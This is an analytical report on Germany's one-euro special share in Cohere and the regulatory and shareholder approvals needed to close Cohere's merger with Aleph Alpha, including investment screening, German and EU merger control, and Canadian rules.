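| Information rights | See accounts, plans and progress on the commitments | Not confirmed |

Some of the unconfirmed rights are likely, since "far-reaching" would be an odd description of a few general promises. The finance ministry's approval also suggests this, because Germany's federal budget code sets conditions for buying into a private company. The state should have an important interest that it cannot serve better another way, its payment must have a fixed limit, and it should obtain adequate influence, especially on the supervisory board or an equivalent body. The one-euro price meets the payment condition, and the influence condition points to a board seat or at least a right to attend meetings,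 though the code allows exceptions.

### What a special share can achieve

The closest recent precedent is the single preferred share, often called a golden share, that the US government received when the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in June 2025. U.S. Steel now needs the president's consent to move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, change its name, shift production or jobs abroad, or cut the investment that Nippon Steel promised. The government can also appoint a director.

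The U.S. government used this power within three months. U.S. Steel told about 800 workers in Granite City, Illinois, that their plant would stop processing steel slabs but that they would still be paid. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, reportedly told the chief executive that the government would invoke its share, and the company reversed the decision.

The threat was credible because the share covers specific decisions and is written into the charter of an American company, which American courts can enforce. Germany would have to rely on Canadian courts to enforce rights in the parent's articles, unless a separate contract specified German law.

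EU governments also have less freedom to use such shares. The EU treaties prohibit restrictions on the movement of capital, including to and from countries outside the Union, and the European Court of Justice has struck down many golden shares because they discourage investors.

One of them was the British government's one-pound special share in BAA, the owner of Heathrow airport. The share let the government veto the sale of certain airports, and BAA's articles barred anyone from holding more than 15 per cent of the votes. Britain argued that these were ordinary company rules that private owners could also adopt. The court rejected this in 2003 because a minister had approved the articles under statutory powers. Three years later, a group led by the Spanish company Ferrovial bought BAA.

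Belgium had won a similar case in 2002. Its special shares in two gas companies let a minister oppose decisions about pipelines and other strategic assets, but only within a short deadline and for reasons that a court could review. The court accepted that the purpose was to protect the energy supply. In 2007, however, it ruled against parts of Germany's Volkswagen law, which gave the federal government and the state of Lower Saxony more influence over the carmaker than their shares alone would have. Germany had defended the law partly as protection for workers, but the court found that it had not shown why workers needed it.

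Germany has a better argument for its special rights in Cohere than Britain had for its rights in BAA. No statute appears to impose Germany's rights, and Cohere agreed to them in a negotiation, as it might with any investor. The argument would be weaker if Cohere had accepted the terms in return for an official approval. A veto to protect AI systems that public authorities depend on would also be easier to defend than one to protect jobs, because the court accepts public security as a justification and generally rejects economic ones. Most of the commitments the ministry named are economic, which matters little if they are only promises by the company but would matter if Germany used them to block a buyer.

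### The case for a German say

Without special rights, Germany would have little formal influence over the combined company. Aleph Alpha's owners are likely to hold around 8 per cent after the October round, and they are not obliged to vote in the national interest. Investment screening can stop a foreign purchase, but it would not prevent Cohere from gradually moving its research from Heidelberg to Toronto.

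At the Berlin announcement in April, Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, said, "Canada is more than a partner, Canada is a friend," as heise online reported. Written guarantees would still apply if relations cooled or Cohere changed its strategy. Cohere's global alliance with the consultancy PwC, announced in October, already gives Germany some reason to want them. The alliance starts in Canada, with no timetable for other countries. Stan (2026), in *PwC and Cohere form an enterprise AI alliance, launching first in Canada*, notes that the announcement did not mention Aleph Alpha. It is normal for a Canadian company to start at home, but German officials would want a contract to counter that tendency.

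There is also a risk that Cohere will later be sold. In May, according to Stan, the Dutch screening office blocked the American company Kyndryl's €100 million purchase of Solvinity, a cloud provider that runs the Netherlands' digital identity system. If the ministry obtained a veto over a sale of Cohere, Germany could refuse a buyer on similar grounds.

The special rights would do less to support Cohere's claim to be a European supplier. The EU's planned Cloud and AI Development Act has four tiers of sovereignty for sensitive public work in fields such as health, finance and the courts. Stan reports that the highest tier requires EU ownership and control, staff who are EU nationals, and independence from non-EU jurisdiction. A single German share would not change the fact that Cohere's existing shareholders were to own about 90 per cent of the combined company, or that the parent is subject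 to Canadian law. The share could still help Cohere win contracts from German ministries, which can weigh such guarantees when the top tier does not apply.

### Whether Germany could enforce the commitments

As the ministry describes them, the commitments would be hard to enforce. A court could not easily measure whether a company has contributed to Germany's competitiveness. A promise to secure jobs is enforceable only if the contract gives a number and a date, which it may well do. The remedy matters as much as the wording. If Cohere closed a laboratory in breach of an ordinary contract, a court might award Germany compensation for its loss, but the state would struggle to prove any loss beyond some missing tax revenue. A fixed penalty or a right to veto the closure would avoid that problem.

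Germany also has no money to withhold, since it is paying only one euro. Its practical leverage is that federal ministries can stop ordering Cohere's software and the government can decline to make the larger investment it is considering. Those threats may be more effective than a lawsuit, but Germany could have made them without owning a share.

Investors worry instead that a government with a veto might refuse a sale at any price, whereas a venture capital fund would use its veto to bargain for a higher one. If an American company offered C$45 billion for Cohere, about a quarter more than October's valuation, and the government refused, the other shareholders would miss out on a gain of more than C$9 billion. Investors who expect this will pay less for their shares.

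The safeguards seem to have had little effect on Cohere's price so far. The company announced them six weeks before the first close of its Series E, and investors in October still accepted a valuation close to the one reported in April. They had probably asked what the safeguards were, but several of them, including Schwarz Group and the Canadian government, have their own reasons to want Cohere to stay independent. A pension fund considering the remaining shares might be more concerned about the safeguards.

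### Two governments as shareholders

Canada obtained commitments similar to Germany's but more detailed in return for investing up to C$1.6 billion. Cohere must give Ottawa regular progress reports, which amount to an information right. Ottawa has not announced a golden share, a veto or a board seat. It needs them less than Berlin does because it pays in stages and the parent company is already subject to Canadian law.

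While Cohere is growing, it can meet both sets of commitments by hiring and keeping headquarters in both countries. If it had to cut jobs, each government could point to its own agreement, and staff in New York or London, whom neither agreement seems to protect, would be the easiest to dismiss. Computing is also likely to cause friction, since money that Cohere spends on a Canadian data centre to satisfy Ottawa does not count as investment in Germany. The two governments would probably take the same position on a sale to an American buyer.

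Germany has a more balanced arrangement with France at KNDS, the maker of the Leopard tank. Euronews' *Germany to take 40% stake in Leopard tank maker KNDS alongside France* (2026) reports that Germany is to take 40 per cent of the company alongside France. Equal stakes allow either government to resist the other, but they risk deadlock. They need not deter other investors. AFP's *France, Germany reach deal on arms maker KNDS, paving way for IPO* (2026) describes the agreement as clearing the way for a stock-market listing. At Cohere, one government would hold up to 4.5 per cent and another a symbolic share, and neither has explained how they would settle a dispute.

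### The larger stake under review

The digital ministry told dpa that the government is examining an option to invest more than the one euro, but did not say how much. *1-Euro-Beteiligung* (2026), on the financial site FinanzNachrichten, describes the stake under review as much larger and mentions the federal budget in connection with it.

At October's price, a 10 per cent stake in Cohere would cost more than €2 billion. Matching Canada's maximum investment would cost about €1 billion. The Bundestag would normally have to approve spending on that scale in the budget. The government could also invest through the state-owned development bank KfW, as it did in 2020 when it bought a stake in the vaccine company CureVac for €300 million.

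A stake the size of Canada's would add few votes, but Germany could pay for it in stages and withhold payments if Cohere broke its promises. The investment would also help Cohere sell the remaining shares in its Series E after November's fall in AI shares. The drawback is that Germany would become a large shareholder in a company that sells software to German ministries. An official choosing between Cohere and Mistral would know that the state had €1 billion at risk in Cohere.

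## Approvals needed to close, and where they stand in December 2026

By early December 2026, neither Cohere nor Aleph Alpha had announced that the merger had closed. *Deutsch-kanadische Kooperation*, from 26 November, describes the merger only as agreed and mentions no clearance. In its September report on the signing, BetaKit said the merger was expected to close "later this year"; by early December, less than four weeks of the year remained.

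In its signing notice, Cohere gave one condition, "final regulatory approvals", and named no authority. "Final" may mean the companies already had some approvals and were waiting for the rest, or only that the decisions must be definitive. The plural suggests at least two approvals, though lawyers often use "regulatory approvals" as a stock phrase.

### German investment screening

Germany's economics ministry can review purchases of German companies by buyers from outside the EU. The Foreign Trade and Payments Act sets the deadlines and bans early completion, while an ordinance under the Act defines which purchases the ministry can review and which buyers must report. UNCTAD's *Investment Laws Navigator*, a database from the UN's trade and development agency, has the official English translation of the ordinance as of April 2022. The changes to these sections in the Bundesgesetzblatt (2023),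 the official law gazette, seem to concern mainly the form of the paperwork.

A new Investment Screening Act is in preparation, but Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026) expected no more than a first draft by the summer. Advant Beiten's *A new era of scrutiny* gives the end of January 2028 as the deadline for adapting national law to the revised EU regulation. The existing rules therefore almost certainly apply to this deal.

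The ministry can intervene when a non-EU buyer reaches 25 per cent of the votes in any German company. The threshold is 20 per cent for most businesses on a list of 27 sensitive types, and 10 per cent for the most sensitive, such as operators of critical infrastructure. Cohere counts as a non-EU buyer despite its second headquarters in Berlin, and buying through a German subsidiary would not change this, because the ordinance also covers indirect purchases. Cohere is acquiring the whole company, so it exceeds all three thresholds, but it must report the purchase only if Aleph Alpha is on the list.

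AI is on the list, but the entry is narrow. It covers goods that use AI to solve specific problems, can optimise their own algorithms and can automatically do one of four things:

- carry out cyberattacks;
- imitate people to spread targeted disinformation;
- evaluate voice communications or identify people remotely, for surveillance that could also serve repression;
- analyse people's movements for the same kind of surveillance.

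Software that helps a public office search its files does not obviously belong there. An ordinary language model doesn't change its own parameters while customers use it, so it probably fails the requirement about optimising its algorithms. A lawyer could argue for including it because any large language model can imitate people and produce disinformation, and the wording covers what the goods can do, whatever the seller intends. Excluding it seems the better reading, but other entries might apply because of Aleph Alpha's government work, including one that covers companies with staff in security-sensitive posts at vital facilities.

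If Aleph Alpha is on the list, Cohere had to notify the ministry immediately after signing and must wait for approval, as Norton Rose Fulbright's *Foreign investment control in Germany* explains. Until approval, the share transfer has no legal effect, and Cohere may not exercise voting rights or receive security-relevant information about Aleph Alpha. A deliberate breach can carry a prison sentence of up to five years. The information ban may delay some of the code review the companies planned in April.

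If Aleph Alpha is not on the list, Cohere may close without the ministry's approval. But the ministry can open a review on its own initiative for up to five years after signing, and if it prohibits the purchase, it can appoint a trustee to unwind it at the buyer's expense. A buyer can remove that risk by applying for a certificate of non-objection. Applying costs little compared with the reported $2 billion in shares Cohere is about to pay, so Cohere has probably filed something with the ministry whether or not Aleph Alpha is on the list.

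The ministry has two months from learning of the contract to open a review. If it doesn't open one in that time, the purchase counts as cleared. A full review takes up to four months from the day the ministry has all the documents, plus three months in difficult cases and one more where defence interests are at stake. Time the ministry spends waiting for further information or negotiating conditions does not count toward the length of the review.

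If Cohere filed on the day of signing, the first period ended in mid-November. A full review opened then could last until mid-March 2027, or until mid-July with both extensions. Dechert says some complex reviews run well past the statutory deadlines. The companies could reasonably expect to close in 2026 only if they expected clearance without a full review or after a very quick one.

A Canadian buyer should not worry the ministry much, but Cohere's government funding raises a formal issue. The ministry can consider whether a foreign government controls the buyer, and under the ordinance such control can include government financing "beyond a minor degree". In October, Canada agreed to invest up to C$1.6 billion, or 23 per cent of the Series E target. That is more than a minor share of the financing, even though Ottawa would own only about 4.5 per cent of the company. The German government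 is unlikely to object because it is becoming a shareholder itself, but if Cohere filed in September, it probably had to update the description of its shareholders.

### Defence work and conditions

A stricter review applies to defence companies. It covers all foreign buyers, including those from the EU, who acquire at least 10 per cent of the votes. A company falls under this review if it makes or controls goods on the military section of Germany's export list, holds secret defence patents, makes certain IT security products for classified material, or runs a facility vital to defence. Companies that used to make military goods and still have the know-how are also covered.

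Having the armed forces as a customer does not by itself make Aleph Alpha a defence company, because the test is what the company makes. A general office assistant for soldiers would not qualify, but software specially designed for a weapon probably would. No public description of Aleph Alpha's military work is detailed enough to show whether it meets the test. If the ministry began the wrong type of review, it could switch to the right one without starting again.

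The ministry can prohibit a purchase or impose instructions on the companies, and it can require regular reports from an independent expert at their expense. According to Dechert, the ministry has been inclined to discuss remedies in some sensitive cases. Plausible conditions for Aleph Alpha would be to keep serving public customers and to limit who can see their data.

The legal basis for such instructions is essential security interests. Promises about jobs and competitiveness are hard to justify on that basis, which may be one reason the government is getting them through its one-euro stake instead.

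### Merger control

Whether companies must notify a competition authority depends mostly on their turnover. Chambers' *Phase Zero*, an article by the German law firm Blomstein, gives the current German thresholds. The companies' combined worldwide turnover must exceed €500 million, and one company must have more than €50 million in Germany and another more than €17.5 million.

An alternative test covers expensive targets with low sales. It keeps the €500 million and €50 million conditions but replaces the €17.5 million condition with a transaction value above €400 million and substantial operations in Germany.

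Aleph Alpha had sales of €41.5 million in 2025. Cohere's actual revenue that year was probably about $120 million (€100 million), so their combined sales were roughly €140 million. With Cohere's recurring revenue of $240 million instead, the total is about €240 million, still less than half of what the test requires. On these figures, the merger of the two companies needs no German filing, although Aleph Alpha's reported value of nearly €1.7 billion is four times the transaction-value threshold.

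Schwarz Group could change that because it is a buyer as well as a seller. It will receive Cohere shares for its stake in Aleph Alpha and is buying more in the Series E, for a total of perhaps 4 per cent plus its earlier holding. If Schwarz were only selling, its turnover would not normally count, because German law includes the turnover of the business that changes hands but not that of a departing owner. Pressefeuer's *Schwarz Gruppe stärkt europäische KI mit Aleph Alpha* gives Schwarz's turnover for the 2024 financial year as €175.4 billion.

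| Condition | Cohere and Aleph Alpha | Schwarz Group and the merged Cohere |
|---|---|---|
| More than €500 million worldwide | No, about €140 million | Yes |
| One company above €50 million in Germany | Almost certainly not | Yes, Schwarz |
| Another company above €17.5 million in Germany | Depends on Cohere's German sales | Probably, through Aleph Alpha |
| Alternative: value above €400 million and German operations | Met, but the first two conditions fail | Met if enough of Schwarz's money buys shares |
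| EU test: two companies each above €250 million in the EU | No | No |

Even a 4 per cent stake can count as a merger under German law, which also covers purchases that give a "competitively significant influence" and sets no minimum percentage for them. SZA's *Mandanteninformation Kartellrecht Januar 2026* (2026), a law firm's client newsletter, reports that the German competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, required a filing when the German football league bought about 6.5 per cent of the sports streaming platform Dyn. Schwarz owns 42.5 per cent of Dyn, so it is probably familiar with the rule.

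Schwarz's purchase of Aleph Alpha shares is more direct evidence. When Schwarz agreed in January to buy Bosch's stake of about 6 per cent, it said the purchase needed the authorities' approval (Schwarz Group, 2026). Schwarz is German, so foreign-investment screening would not normally apply, and the approval was most likely merger clearance. Schwarz's lawyers apparently thought that about 20 per cent of Aleph Alpha, together with the vetoes that heise online described, amounted to significant influence. Schwarz will own a smaller percentage of Cohere, but it is also Cohere's lead investor, cloud supplier and customer.

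If Schwarz does gain such influence, the remaining conditions are easy to meet. The merged company will exceed the €17.5 million threshold if Aleph Alpha earned more than about 42 per cent of its 2025 sales in Germany. If Schwarz buys Series E shares before the merger, the alternative test may apply. Schwarz has pledged €500 million, and the amount spent on shares will exceed the €400 million threshold if less than a fifth of the pledge goes to research or anything else.

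Cohere's own German operations could count even if they are small. The Federal Court of Justice confirmed a broad approach in the Meta/Kustomer case in June 2025. According to Chambers, Kustomer had fewer than ten German business customers and made less than 1 per cent of its turnover in Germany.

A filing by Schwarz therefore looks more likely than one for the merger itself, and it could be one of the "final regulatory approvals". The Bundeskartellamt takes up to one month for simple cases and up to five for difficult ones. Cohere and Aleph Alpha both sell AI platforms to public bodies, but they are small compared with their American rivals. The authority might look harder at Schwarz's position as a supplier. CFi.CN's *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场* (2026) reports that Schwarz is building a German data centre for 100,000 AI chips, and a rival cloud company could fear losing access to Cohere's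 models. Even so, the authority will most likely clear the filing within the first month.

EU merger control does not apply in either case. The main test requires two companies with more than €250 million each in EU sales, and Cohere and Aleph Alpha together sold less than that worldwide. A lower alternative test still requires two companies with more than €100 million each in EU sales, spread over at least three countries. The EU has no test based on transaction value. Its separate rules on foreign subsidies, which could matter because of the Canadian money, require notification only when the EU target has at least €500 million in sales there.

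Schwarz would probably still have to make a filing if the deal were delayed into 2027. A draft reform would raise the three German thresholds to €750 million, €75 million and €20 million, but Aleph Alpha's sales would still exceed the lowest of these. The reform would also extend the transaction-value test to targets that are only expected to become active in Germany. BDI's *12. Amendment to the German Act Against Restraints of Competition (GWB)*, from the Federation of German Industries, objects that companies cannot reliably predict when that rule would apply, but this objection doesn't affect the deal because Aleph Alpha is already active in Germany.

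### The Canadian side

The Investment Canada Act covers foreign investment in Canadian businesses, so it can apply to the Cohere shares that Germans receive when Cohere buys Aleph Alpha. Aleph Alpha's owners are due about a tenth of Cohere before dilution, and under the Act a holding below a third of a corporation's votes normally does not count as control. They therefore do not need to show that the investment would be a net benefit to Canada, the usual test for large takeovers.

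The Act's national security provisions apply to stakes of any size. If investors file voluntarily, the government has 45 days to act. If they don't, it generally has up to five years to open a review. The minister can also decide that a foreign government controls a Canadian company in fact, even with very few votes, and a German veto over a sale of Cohere could raise that question. But Ottawa has agreed to become a shareholder itself and is unlikely to object.

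The Competition Act requires advance notice only if the target has more than about C$93 million in Canadian assets or sales. Aleph Alpha has worldwide sales of €41.5 million (about C$70 million) and no known business in Canada. Buyers of shares in a private company such as Cohere must give notice only if they would hold more than 35 per cent of the votes. Neither the merger nor the German investments should therefore require notice.

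### Shareholder approval

Aleph Alpha's shareholders had probably agreed to the deal by September. Schwarz Digits had said in April that shareholder approval was needed, but Cohere no longer listed it in September. What the shareholders had to approve depends on the legal form of the deal.

The simplest way to structure the deal is a share exchange, in which each owner of Aleph Alpha transfers its shares to Cohere. Every owner must sign, unless the owners had earlier agreed to a drag-along clause, which lets a majority force the rest to sell on the same terms. The other way is a statutory merger of the two legal entities, which in Germany requires three quarters of the votes cast. Jonas Andrulis, the co-founder who left, could block a merger alone if he still has his 28 per cent. Under either structure, he had to consent or be bound by an earlier agreement, and Schwarz may also have had a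 veto.

Cohere described its contract as an agreement "with Aleph Alpha" and did not mention Aleph Alpha's shareholders. They may have signed the same document or a separate one, and a few small shareholders may not have signed yet.

Cohere's directors can usually issue new shares without a general shareholder vote. But venture investors often have a contractual right to approve a large purchase, and they would normally give that approval before the parties sign.

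### What is on record

The table separates published facts from legal requirements and guesses.

| Approval | Published | Required by law | Best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| German investment screening | No filing or decision | If Aleph Alpha is on the list; otherwise voluntary | Filed around the signing |
| German merger control, Cohere and Aleph Alpha | No filing or decision | No, on reported sales | None needed |
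| German merger control, Schwarz and Cohere | No filing or decision | If Schwarz gains significant influence | Filed, or soon to be |
| EU merger control | No filing or decision | No | None needed |
| Investment Canada Act | No filing or decision | No net-benefit approval; security review possible | No objection |
| Canada's Competition Act | No filing or decision | No | None needed |
| Aleph Alpha's owners | A condition in April, absent in September | Yes | Given by the signing |

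The economics ministry keeps its investment screening reviews confidential, so the lack of published decisions is weak evidence about where screening stands. The Bundeskartellamt publishes a list of the mergers it is reviewing, but neither the companies nor journalists covering the deal have mentioned an entry for it.

The companies have not announced a closing, which suggests that at least one step remained open. If they had filed in September, the ministry had not opened a full review within its first two months, and nothing else was outstanding, they could have closed in the second half of November. The reason for the delay could be a full review, a late filing or Schwarz's merger clearance. It could also be the German state's stake, which the finance ministry had approved by 26 November, if the contract makes closing depend on it.

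### If closing slips or fails

Aleph Alpha can afford a delay of a few months. If it has kept spending at the 2025 rate, it will have about €43 million in the bank at the end of 2026, and six more months would cost around €12 million. The greater worry is its customers, because a public office choosing software for the next five years has good reason to wait until it knows whether Cohere will keep PhariaAI, Aleph Alpha's platform. Staff in Heidelberg face the same uncertainty about their jobs.

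If the merger failed, Aleph Alpha would need a new plan and perhaps new leaders, since its co-chief executive Ilhan Scheer and co-founder Samuel Weinbach have accepted posts at Cohere. Schwarz could easily keep Aleph Alpha going, because a year of losses at the 2025 rate would equal about 5 to 7 per cent of the sum Schwarz pledged to Cohere. Another buyer would offer less because the first sale had collapsed, especially after November's fall in AI shares.

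Cohere would lose about 200 employees it was counting on, along with contracts and contacts in the German public sector that would take years to build from Toronto. Its finances would suffer less. If the October valuation included Aleph Alpha at a tenth of the pre-money value, removing the shares attributed to it would lower that value from C$28.7 billion to C$25.8 billion at the same share price. A full Series E would then bring the post-money value to C$32.8 billion, and the new investors would own 21.3 per cent of Cohere instead of 19.6 per cent. They might still feel that they had paid for a European business they did not get.

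Whether the investors could take their money back depends on contracts that Cohere has not published. Schwarz has the clearest reason to ask for a right to withdraw its money, because the merger would turn its stake in Aleph Alpha into Cohere shares and bring business to its cloud. Its €500 million is about 12 per cent of the full round, so Cohere could do without it. But Cohere would have to explain to the other investors why the lead investor had left.
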